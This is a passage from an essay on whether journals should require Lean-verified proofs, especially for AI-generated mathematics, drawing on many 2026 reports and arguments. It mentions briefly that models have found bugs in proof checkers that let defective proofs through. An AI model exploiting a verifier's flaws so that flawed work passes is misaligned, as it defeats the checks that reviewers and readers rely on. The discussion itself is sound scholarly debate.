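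About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not, as Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. This is weak evidence that Lean kept the other papers safe. A single mistake accounts for all three withdrawals, and since more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, the odds were better than even that it would turn up among those. Buzzard's post, written five weeks after the release, mentions only three withdrawals, which could mean either that the model makes very few mistakes or that few people have read the manuscripts closely. For some of the papers with Lean code, the code does not cover the main theorem.

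The release does establish the size of the problem, which has begun to affect journals. Lehalle reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed several of them and that they have stopped evaluating new manuscripts as a result, and cites a notice from the editors of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. Riehl, who edits a journal in a field of long and technical papers, is "extremely concerned" about AI-generated proofs. She observes that much of the mathematics the best models write is pretty good, but all of it looks good. Referees can usually spot careless human authors by their careless writing, but that signal is disappearing. Buzzard's distrust began earlier. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he says that in about 2017 he realized he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details, and took up Lean.

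The journalist Kevin Hartnett, whose history of Lean, *The Proof in the Code*, came out in June 2026, concludes that some layer of formal verification will become mandatory, though it need not be Lean. His claim is more careful than that of Simons Foundation's *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code* (2026), which advertises Lean as a "truth machine" and so promises more than a kernel can deliver. According to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, which reports an interview with him, Hartnett expects the volume of AI-generated mathematics to soon make informal human checking impossible. One of the interviewers suggested that proof assistants might instead follow chaos theory, which caused great excitement and then became a specialty that most mathematicians ignore. Hartnett replied that this comparison misses the scale of the change.

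Hartnett's reasoning applies most directly to mathematics written by AI systems, and the doctoral student wrote without one. It extends to everyone only with the further point that editors cannot reliably tell AI-written papers from human-written ones, because disclosure rules are so easy to ignore. With a single rule for all papers, editors would not have to ask. This is probably the best reason for a universal rule, but such a rule would treat honest authors as suspects because editors cannot identify the dishonest ones. It also would not have applied to OpenAI's manuscripts, which the company published without a journal.

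### From a norm to a rule

Mathematicians already accept a version of the requirement in principle. Bernstein quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in 2019 that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they mean they agree that all the ideas for a formal proof are in place and only "massive rote coding work" remains, which none of them intends to do. If AI systems will now do that work, mathematicians lose their main excuse for leaving it undone.

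Bernstein found formalization manageable even by hand, at a few weeks for each of four papers, though he estimated months for two others that relied on background missing from the libraries. But as formalization takes less work, the case for requiring authors to do it also weakens. In his article with Asok, Buzzard wonders whether AI systems will eventually "eat the literature" by formalizing whatever mathematicians have published. If they can, a journal or any reader could have a paper checked without the author's help.

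Bernstein still gives reasons to ask the author for a checked proof. The author already knows how the proof works, and finding a mistake before publication saves other people's time. The author also gets credit for both the proof and its formalization, whereas someone who formalizes it later has to argue about who really proved the theorem. These are good reasons for authors to formalize their own proofs, but Bernstein doesn't propose that journals require it.

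The comparison with earlier standards does not fully justify a rule either. In the Simons Foundation's overview, Alex Kontorovich likens Lean to LaTeX, the typesetting program that was unpopular at first and that nearly all mathematicians now use, and he expects Lean to be as common in a few generations. But authors took up LaTeX largely because it made their own work easier. Voevodsky expected proof assistants to spread in a similar way, first to a small group, then to graduate schools and finally to undergraduate courses, perhaps over decades. Riehl asked in her talk whether mathematicians agreed on the new way of proving things, and answered "Absolutely not!" She estimated that most departments had few people, if any, who actively worked with proof assistants. A journal that tried to speed up adoption by requiring Lean files from every author would need referees from those same departments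 to read the formal statements.

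## The case for requiring checked proofs of some work only

A narrower rule would exempt the doctoral student's paper and require a checked proof only where authors cannot vouch for the argument themselves, which in practice mostly means results obtained with AI. Referees would get help with the papers they have most reason to distrust, and mathematicians who work without AI would carry on as before.

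Axel Boldt's *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (August 2026) gives the fullest argument for this position. Boldt, who teaches mathematics at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, wrote it after AI systems had settled several well-known conjectures. He thought existing norms, including the Leiden Declaration's advice on formal proofs, were too weak for such results.

### Boldt's three demands

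Boldt wants anyone who reports a result obtained with a language model to supply a human explanation, a formalization and the prompts.

AI-written proofs need explanation because they often spell out routine steps at length and treat the new idea too briefly. Referees complained of this in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. Boldt suspects that the models do this because routine steps appear so often in their training data. The author should correct the balance, find earlier work and say why the result matters. Boldt also expects authors to understand every argument completely, since they take responsibility for it.

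He wants the formalization because models learn to produce text that looks like a proof but can contain subtle errors. He admits that the formal statement may not match the informal one, and that models have found bugs in proof checkers that let defective proofs through. He still thinks a formalized proof is easier to check and much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal argument. He would not require the code to meet Mathlib's conventions, because that takes specialist knowledge.

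Authors should disclose their prompts, the exact model and any harness, the software that feeds a model further prompts and tools. Boldt fears that prompting could become a secret art, like solving the cubic equation in the sixteenth century. He praises OpenAI for publishing the whole two-page prompt behind its July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, although the company did not name the model version. The prompt had several agents try different approaches while others looked for mistakes. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks AI companies for similar details, the estimated cost, and the number of comparable problems on which the models failed.

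Other mathematicians may learn from prompts how to use the tools, but prompts give a referee almost no evidence about whether the theorem is true. Only the formalization can replace the referee's check of correctness.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Boldt expects authors to object that these demands are unfair because other mathematicians don't face them. He replies that authors who rely on language models "already do substantially less work than other mathematicians" and should therefore face a higher "burden of proof". He adds that the demands would protect referees from large numbers of quickly generated, low-quality papers and increase human understanding.

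The point about work is the weakest of these. A proof is no more doubtful because it came easily, and nobody asks for extra evidence when a mathematician finds a one-page argument in an afternoon. If the complaint is that the author did less, the natural remedy is to give less credit. Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes this in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). He would subtract from an author's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, but he would judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI.

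A better reason is the growing number of papers. AI has made papers much quicker to write than to check, so it seems fair to require authors to do some of the checking. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 47,127 entries in arXiv's mathematics listings from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than a year earlier. The number of authors with five or more submissions rose by 81.6%. These counts cannot show how much of the growth AI caused, but mathematics grew about 12% more than the trends in other fields would have predicted.

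Some of the new submissions are deliberate wastes of referees' time. Kretschmer describes one SODA paper whose authors admitted in their reply to the reviewers that they had never read it. They wanted to find out whether generated papers could get past referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments. Compulsory formalization would at least have made that experiment more work.

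A referee also relies on the author having understood every step, and when nobody has, a proof assistant's kernel can supply some of the missing assurance. This is probably the best argument for a limited rule, but it is in tension with Boldt's demand for complete understanding. An author who meets that demand can vouch for the paper as well as the doctoral student can. To require a formalization anyway, Boldt has to assume that AI errors survive careful reading. That was a reasonable fear in June, when First Proof's referees found no acceptable solution from any of four AI systems to three of its ten problems. It is less reasonable now that OpenAI has withdrawn only three of its 722 October manuscripts, unless few people have read the rest.

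The opposite case, a checked proof that mathematicians did not yet understand, appeared in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks on a formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and members of the Lean community independently compiled and checked it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

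Such a proof meets Boldt's demand for formalization but not his demand for explanation. Tao had already taken a similar position in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), writing that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". He suggested that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. A journal that followed either of them would have to reject such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rejecting it would do little harm, absurd as that sounds, because anyone can already download the proof and rely on the theorem.

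### Other ways to protect referees

Authors could get an outside review before they submit. The closest existing rule is an arXiv penalty, reported by The Aperiodical. After a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, an author may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. This reduces the work for arXiv's moderators but shifts the checking to journal referees, who are in short supply.

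A public site could spread the work more widely. Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, describes one that he has built with colleagues in *ProofForum* (2026). He wants people to post AI-generated proofs there so that others can point out gaps, repair them, recognize known results and eventually certify that an argument seems correct. A result would gradually gain what he calls "collective mathematical confidence". The site would also record failed attempts so that groups do not repeat the same computation.

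As an experiment, Trombetti has posted AI-written papers without checking every detail himself. The papers claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He values Lean and welcomes Palomar, a new registry of Lean-verified results. But, like Lehalle, he thinks mathematicians want a proof to do more than certify a result, for instance to show which hypothesis is essential to it.

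ProofForum will work only if experts volunteer. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but that in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check them. Some of the people who submitted these proofs say they are not qualified to judge them. If Erdős's problems cannot attract enough readers, an obscure lemma in group theory probably won't either. A formalization rule has the advantage here, because a kernel can check a formal proof even if no expert is interested in the problem.

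Tao also suggests that journals could screen submissions automatically for missing attribution, inadequate verification or incoherent writing, much as they now screen for plagiarism. He does not think this could replace referees, but it would spare them the worst papers.

Disclosure is the least burdensome requirement for authors. Kretschmer blames SODA's failure on a vague policy and wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. With a good statement, a referee would know which proofs to read most carefully, but would still have to read them.

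### Hard cases

It is no longer unusual for a doctoral student's paper to contain a lemma found by AI. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to read the AI disclosures in all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They found 3,575 papers that disclosed some use, and in 1,712 of these AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, most often to a proof. Only 427 reported AI help with formalization or verification, so a rule like Boldt's would require something that most of these authors apparently don't do now.

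One compromise is to require a formal proof of the lemma alone. That would catch a mistake in the lemma but not in how the student uses it, such as applying it to an object that fails one of its hypotheses. Boldt would apparently require a formalization even from a student who has since mastered the lemma's proof.

An author might also hide the use of AI to escape the rule. Software can now catch authors who do this carelessly. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took proofs from arXiv papers written before ChatGPT, had 15 language models write replacements, and trained a detector on images of the pages. With a threshold that wrongly flags one human-written passage in a thousand, it caught 92% of the proofs by the strongest models. The leading commercial detector, Pangram 4, caught 32% when given text extracted from the PDF. Even the better detector would be awkward to use against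 an individual, because an honest author with 30 proofs would have about a 3% chance of at least one false flag if its errors were independent.

Requiring formal proofs would not catch careful cheats. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) warns that companies could mass-produce correct AI proofs and sell the authorship to mathematicians, who would only have to rewrite the text by hand to defeat a detector. Formalization would not stop these companies and might even help them filter out bad proofs before selling the rest.

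The rule could also discourage authors from disclosing their use of AI. Mathematicians lose little by disclosing it at present, and a growing number do. Elsewhere, fear of stigma seems to have kept authors quiet. Researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 acknowledged AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules on their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). If every disclosure led to weeks of formalization, mathematicians would have a much stronger motive to stay silent. Tao thinks covert use should be avoided "at all costs".

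Mathlib lacks definitions that some fields need. Boldt's concession on Mathlib's conventions helps a little, since authors could write rough definitions of their own, but no reviewer would have confirmed that these were right. The September recommendations let authors assume accepted results, which helps with missing theorems but not missing definitions, because authors can't state a theorem in Lean, and so can't assume it, without the definitions it uses. A limited rule would therefore need to exempt these fields, or it would discourage people from using AI in them.

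A limited rule exempts authors who use no AI, which is its clearest advantage over a universal one, but it raises a different problem for authors with weak AI tools. A student who got a lemma from a free chatbot might have to formalize it by hand, while a colleague with an expensive subscription could use the model that found the lemma to formalize it. DeepTech reports on a survey by three graduate students at MIT, which drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs. More than 60% of those who used AI in their research paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. In the same survey, 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026). The respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not hold for young mathematicians in general.

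### Whether a limited rule would stay limited

A rule for AI-assisted papers would no longer be limited if most papers were AI-assisted. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a count for the research group Epoch AI, is one of several recent measurements of AI use in papers.

| Source | What it measures | Period in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrishami | preprints that acknowledge AI use | April → August | 4% → 25% |
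| Abrishami | preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution | August | 6% |
| Jin and colleagues | submissions that disclose AI use | March → 1–20 August | 4.75% → 24.14% |
| Jin and colleagues | submissions that disclose AI use in the mathematics | March → 1–20 August | 1.39% → 14.09% |
| Huang and colleagues | proofs that a detector flags as AI-written | August | 17.6% |
| De Bie | papers in two fields that report AI use for the mathematics | one week in September | 35% |

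The August figures of 6% and 14% differ mainly because the researchers used different thresholds for a serious contribution. A journal's wording could therefore double the number of authors its rule covers. All the counts based on disclosure miss authors who disclose nothing.

The trend matters more than any single figure. In the monthly counts by Jin and colleagues, the share of papers with AI in the mathematics rose from about 4% in June to 7% in July and 14% in August. Two more doublings would take it past half. De Bie's figure suggests that some fields may be well on the way to that level, although he probably counted some uses, such as literature searches, that Jin and colleagues would not have included.

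If most papers use enough AI to need a checked proof under the rule, Boldt's answer to the charge of unfairness fails. He justified the heavier burden on their authors by comparing them with mathematicians who do more of the work themselves, and few of those would be left. His point about protecting referees would still hold, but it applies to every paper and so supports a universal rule. Authors who work without AI would also come under pressure to supply checked proofs, because editors could not easily confirm that they had used none, and a checked proof would be the simplest way to settle the question.

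A rule based on understanding could stay narrow even if every mathematician used AI, because it would cover only papers that no author can explain. Editors would have to find out what authors understand, and Dolores-Cuenca points out that no step in journal review does this now. They could use Tao's test of an expert-level talk. But Dolores-Cuenca also notes that a speaker can give a poor talk because of nerves, a language barrier or inexperience. An expert in the field would also have to attend, probably someone the journal would otherwise have asked to referee the paper.

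## The case against a requirement

The critics with the best case against a requirement accept that proof assistants catch mistakes and don't want to ban them. They think mathematicians also want things from a proof that a kernel cannot supply, and that a requirement would make people spend time on certification instead. Three computer scientists made this argument in 1979, long before Lean, in a dispute about computer programs.

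### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

In the 1970s some researchers hoped to prove programs correct with long formal derivations, the way they imagined mathematicians proved theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians don't work this way. In their account, someone who finds a proof looks for a colleague to tell. If friends find it believable, the author writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. After publication, readers restate the argument in their own terms, generalize it, use the theorem in their own proofs and connect it with other subjects. When Paul Cohen used a new technique called forcing in set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood the proof. Others then reinterpreted forcing in algebraic language and found new uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students routinely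 learned it.

De Millo and colleagues argued that a formal verification goes through none of this because nobody can bear to read one, and that people either believe it blindly or not at all. They also doubted that formal proofs of serious theorems were practical, citing an estimate that a proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would need about 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis.

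De Millo and colleagues were wrong about the practicality of formal proofs. Lean's kernel has accepted Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which at 50 lines to a page would be well over a hundred times as long. One of their examples also weakens their case. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the Americans. De Millo and colleagues use the story to show how little a single proof settles, but these readers had every reason to look for a mistake and still missed one that a proof assistant would have found.

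The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal. In his summary of the letter, he grants that the 1979 paper made excellent observations but accuses it of presenting a false choice between ignoring verification and accepting the claims of its most naive supporters. The same objection applies to mathematics, where even Voevodsky expected referees to keep judging whether a result was interesting after computers took over the checking.

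The Riemann hypothesis is also the hardest test of the claim about belief. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, recounts the events in the history *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). Alpöge released the proof as Lean code on 20 November with a four-page note instead of a paper, explaining that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof, before anyone had written it out for human readers.

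Fukui concludes that De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would end up. People had written and vetted the formal statement years earlier, and people ran the checks. He compares the case with Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the ABC conjecture, which the journal of Mochizuki's own institute published in 2021 but the field has still not accepted. If the only question is whether a theorem is true, the 1979 account no longer covers every case.

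### Specification, regress and utility

Two of the three returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. They also make three objections, which they name specification, regress and utility, to the idea that a checked proof settles the matter.

The familiar specification objection is that the formal definitions may not match the problem. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula of 1750, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find one.

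A formal definition can fail to match what its author meant, which is a real problem but a weak argument against formalizing. If Euler had defined a solid in Lean in a way that allowed picture frames, his formula would have been false, and Lean would have rejected every attempted proof. The danger is a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove than the author intended. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no further program can remove that danger. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question, and somebody then has to check that version too. A person must eventually judge what the symbols mean, whether or not formalization is compulsory.

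DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same month, refuted this.

The regress objection concerns the checker. DeMillo and Lipton argue that anyone who accepts OpenAI's Lean proofs must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They recall Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that reading a program's code is not enough, because the tools that compile it could be corrupt. They are wrong that the model must be trusted, since the kernel checks a proof whatever produced it. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of three manuscripts as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but none of the three came with Lean code. Their concern about the kernel is better founded, because people found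 faults in it during the summer of 2026. Such faults would matter more under a requirement, because every journal would depend on the same software.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, makes a version of the objection that would hold even if the software had no bugs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he regards a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when compelled. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof has taken no part in that dialogue. He is right, but mathematicians already take most of the theorems they cite on authority, and a proof assistant's kernel is a better authority on correctness than one busy referee.

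The utility objection is that a proof nobody can read is of little use, even if the statement is right and the kernel faultless. DeMillo and Lipton argue that such a proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified. Mathematicians read proofs to find techniques they can use on other problems, and a graduate student can learn none from an unreadable file. DeMillo and Lipton fear that such proofs will stop mathematics from progressing.

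So far this has not happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt", and mathematicians began working to close it at once. By 25 November somebody had proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. A 265-page guide has appeared, though it leaves 13 hypotheses unproved, and three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to produce a readable proof. Hadari and Koberda (2026) report in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that the October manuscripts also prompted seminars and expositions written by people. But few theorems attract volunteers as the Riemann hypothesis does, and most of the 722 manuscripts will wait much longer for a reader.

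Utility is the strongest of the three objections, but it applies only when a formal proof replaces an explanation. A journal could require both, which would only take more of its authors' time. DeMillo and Lipton say they don't want to ban Lean proofs any more than long, boring calculations, and would leave it to whoever produces a result to persuade other mathematicians that it deserves their attention. They suggest that an AI company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones, and send somebody to explain the proof and answer questions. The doctoral student with the 60-page paper could do this without Lean, but Alpöge, by his own account, probably could not have done it in November.

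### Who would do the permitting

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, raised the question of compulsion before AI systems could write Lean proofs in bulk. In his talk *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* (2021), he asked whether mathematicians would come to see machine verification as obligatory, and what they would then give up. He said he would try to formulate the question without answering it, and dwelt on the word "permitted" because it implies that somebody has the power to refuse.

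Harris's precedent is LaTeX. Mathematicians once had professional typists for technical manuscripts, and now they typeset their own. Harris thinks publishers made that decision and the leaders of the profession went along with it. The usual explanation is that authors chose LaTeX because it was better, and both can be true. Harris expects publishers and the profession's leaders to decide about proof assistants too. Once formalizing seems as easy as typing, publishers can require it and leave the painstaking part of refereeing to the software. He worries that nobody except the author would then need to understand the proof.

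To show what mathematicians would give up, Harris lists what they admire in a proof: its beauty, the understanding it gives, its influence on later work and its validity. A checker helps only with validity, which he considers almost always routine. He illustrates the other qualities with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If ten experts wrote it out, they would produce ten different versions, each missing some details, and all ten would call their version Wiles's proof. For Harris, what Wiles published is "the point of departure for an open-ended dialogue". A Lean file fixes one version in complete detail, but the ten experts could still write theirs.

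Harris also compares mathematics with medicine, where he expects that a doctor who reads scans without a machine will one day be guilty of malpractice. He asks whether any of this applies to mathematics, and it seems to apply weakly at most. A misread scan can kill a patient, whereas a false lemma in number theory usually wastes some of other number theorists' time. A compulsory rule therefore needs a justification other than safety, such as the referees' workload.

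In *Replies to my fan mail*, a later reply to Lean users on Silicon Reckoner, Harris objects to the view that mathematicians are wrong to decline formalization and will eventually be compelled to take it up, but he has no quarrel with people who find it enjoyable or enlightening. He concedes that a "formalization diktat" for publishing would be as irrelevant to the content of mathematics as the obligation to use LaTeX, though more disruptive to the train of thought. This weakens his case, because if the content would be unaffected, his objection comes down to disruption, which AI systems that write the Lean code reduce.

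Massot, one of the Lean users Harris was answering, had tried in his own essay to reassure wary colleagues that formalizers want to add to the mathematician's tools without losing any. He was not defending a requirement, and his answer is a good one while formalizing is voluntary. It fails once journals require a checked proof, because a doctoral student can then no longer publish a correct paper without one.

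His claim that formalizing can increase understanding does not depend on whether it is voluntary. He hopes for documents that let readers expand any step to the detail they need. These might preserve difficult results whose specialists are growing old, such as Michael Freedman's classification of a large class of four-dimensional spaces. Authors who have a formal proof could also explain their ideas more loosely. When Johan Commelin and others formalized Peter Scholze's theorem, Commelin found that a much simpler tool could replace sophisticated machinery in the proof.

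Fukui had a similar experience with his own failed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer advised him to formalize the argument, and in Lean he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over. He had relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but the proof needed their values never to be squares. The polynomial t² + 1, for instance, is not a square, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is.

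Fukui learned this even though AI agents did most of the typing, because he followed the work closely enough to see where it stopped. An author who hands a finished PDF to an AI system to meet a journal's requirement may learn only that the file passed. The gains in understanding that Massot describes are therefore a poor argument for a requirement, since people who formalize only because they must are the least likely to get them.

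### Understanding as the aim

The line critics quote most comes from William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Collas (2026) recounts that Thurston, in a well-known essay on proof and progress, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems.

The mathematician David Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, builds on Thurston in his spring 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He admits that mathematicians have always rewarded theorems above everything else. He thinks this worked because nobody could prove a hard theorem without inventing new concepts, so the theorem was evidence of the invention. AI systems can now produce the theorem without the concepts. If Bessis is right, a rule requiring checked proofs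 would certify the part of a mathematician's work that is no longer scarce.

He also explains that the errors that worried Voevodsky are usually fixable because the authors understood what they were doing and were nearly always heading in the right direction. A correct proof that nobody understands adds nothing to the mathematics that people can build on. He expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and an unintelligible one that he calls "Mathslop".

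Bessis's main example is Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on how densely spheres can pack in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had spent years formalizing it when the company Math Inc used an AI system to finish the job, in some 200,000 lines that nobody had audited. The company took the credit for being first, which left the volunteers little reward for turning the code into something others could use. Massot, who had promised that proof assistants would remove nothing, reacted bitterly to this careless use of one. He predicted that AI companies would make the area a wasteland and that mathematicians would never get the better understanding they had hoped for from formalization. A rule that drove thousands of authors to generate such files in a hurry would probably make this worse.

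In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Akshay Venkatesh (2025), another Fields medallist, examines what makes a proof intelligible and speculates that automation may drastically change the concepts mathematicians use. He compares his own solution of a competition problem with that of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n, and the only answer is a = b = 1.

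Venkatesh began, as number theorists habitually do, with remainders on division by a prime number. These obey the ordinary rules of school algebra, including division, so he could rely on old intuitions. AlphaProof went straight to remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, so dividing one remainder by another can fail. A kernel would accept either route. Venkatesh thinks that mathematicians made arithmetic modulo a prime a central concept because it suits human minds, and that a machine has no particular reason to use it. In a more extreme case he gives, a program proved that a single complicated equation is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. He says he could never use that definition in his course.

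These arguments support a demand for explanations, which Boldt and Tao also make, but they don't show that a checked proof does harm when a good explanation comes with it. To argue against requiring checked proofs, the critics must also claim that certification leaves less time for explaining and discovering. Lance Fortnow makes this claim in Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026). He worries that converting proofs to Lean, even with help from AI, takes time away from finding new ones, and he is not sure what mathematicians gain from it besides certainty. His objection is strong only while the conversion takes a significant part of an author's time.

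### Earlier campaigns for rigour

Mathematicians have tightened their standards before, and Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* describes how this happened in calculus. Newton and Leibniz had left its basic notions vague, which caused little trouble for 150 years because scientists learned when they could trust the methods. In the early nineteenth century, mathematicians ran into infinite sums and jagged curves that defied their intuition. To deal with these cases, Abel, Cauchy and Weierstrass went back to the definitions of function, limit and continuity, and their work led to modern analysis.

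Some people complained about rigor, including the physicist Oliver Heaviside, who wrote in 1899 of "the wet blankets of the rigorists". But mathematicians also developed frameworks that let people like him go on calculating freely. David Hilbert approved of rigor coming later. He wrote in 1905 that scientists should first find comfortable rooms to wander around in, and strengthen the foundations only when there are signs that they cannot support the building.

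Bourbaki, a secret society of mostly French mathematicians, formed in the 1930s to write a better textbook. Its members produced more than 40 volumes in an austere style that stated results as generally as possible and gave hardly any examples or intuition. Mathematicians almost everywhere adopted the style. It suited algebra and topology but not combinatorics or graph theory, which are concrete and visual, and prestigious institutions in the United States and parts of Europe sidelined both subjects for decades. Béla Bollobás, a combinatorialist at Cambridge, recalls that graph theory was known as "the slum of topology". The two fields thrived where Bourbaki had little influence, as in Hungary.

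Bourbaki's record is mixed. Massot values the style because it forces mathematicians to understand what makes an argument work. The Italian school of algebraic geometry faded as Bourbaki's influence spread, and with it a geometric way of thinking, but that school had published many false results. It is also unclear how much Bourbaki caused the neglect of graph theory. Hungary had strong combinatorialists, who would probably have flourished anyway.

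The comparison with Lean is also imperfect because Bourbaki's style discouraged concrete arguments, whereas a proof assistant's kernel accepts any valid proof, however concrete or inelegant. The four colour theorem and the unit distance counterexample, for example, both have machine-checked proofs. But according to Quanta Magazine, Lean and its library suit number theory better than graph theory, so a single shared library could still favour some subjects.

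Every mathematics student now has to learn Weierstrass's nineteenth-century definition of a limit, and supporters of a requirement can cite this as a precedent. But the definition spread because it solved problems mathematicians already had. By Hilbert's test, mathematicians should strengthen the parts of mathematics where weaknesses have begun to appear. AI-written proofs that no referee has time to read are obvious candidates, and so are fields like Voevodsky's. The test gives no reason to formalize the doctoral student's paper, which a referee can follow.

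The Bourbaki group had no power to compel anyone. Its members wrote books, other mathematicians imitated them, and whole subjects lost standing without any journal changing its policy. If proof assistants favour some kinds of mathematics, opponents of a requirement will not protect the others just by preventing one.

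## Whether formalizing is cheap enough to demand

A rule requiring formalization would be a very different proposal if it took each author an afternoon than if it took a year. Fortnow's complaint that Lean takes time away from finding new proofs is a strong objection only if formalizing is slow, and Boldt's demand for a formalization of every AI-assisted result is reasonable only if it is fairly quick. Formalizing was slow for decades but became much quicker in 2026, though far more so for some papers than for others.

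### Proofs formalized by hand

Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, using Rocq. He then led a team that formalized the odd order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963. The theorem is that every finite group (a system of symmetries) with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built from commutative pieces. The original proof has 255 pages. Fifteen people worked on the formal version, which took six years and, as Bernstein reports, more than 150,000 lines. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took eleven years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, the check that Peter Scholze requested, ran from December 2020 to July 2022, according to *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026).

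Hales wrote in 2008 that formalizing one page of textbook mathematics took a week, or $150 at an outsourced wage. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison estimated that an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day, if everything went well. Formalizing the doctoral student's 60-page paper would take 60 weeks or $9,000 at Hales's rate, and two to four months without a day off at the expert's rate.

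Bernstein thinks the famous projects made formalizing look harder than it is, partly because people quote lines of code instead of time. He twice formalized one of his own papers, whose theorem statements and proofs fill 5.5 ordinary pages. The Lean version took 15 days and 3,632 lines, and the HOL Light version took 12 days and 9,317 lines. He considered this time reasonable because the rest of the research on his four formalized papers had taken about a year. At his Lean rate, though, the student would need more than five months, which few supervisors would consider reasonable.

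### Papers and textbooks in 2026

The first large formalization by AI systems with a published cost was of a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team based mainly at Meta gave the book to some 30,000 AI agents, separate copies of a language model that each did a small task. Some agents wrote formal statements, some proved them, and others reviewed the results. Within a week they had formalized all 340 theorems and definitions that the team had chosen as targets, including the proofs, in 130,000 lines of Lean.

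The computing cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. Hales had quoted $150 in 2008, so at first the agents saved time but not money. The team thought the price could fall three- to tenfold without better models, because about half of all the text the agents read was read by agents that stopped when the system was restarted. But at $200 a page, formalizing the student's paper in March 2026 would have cost $12,000.

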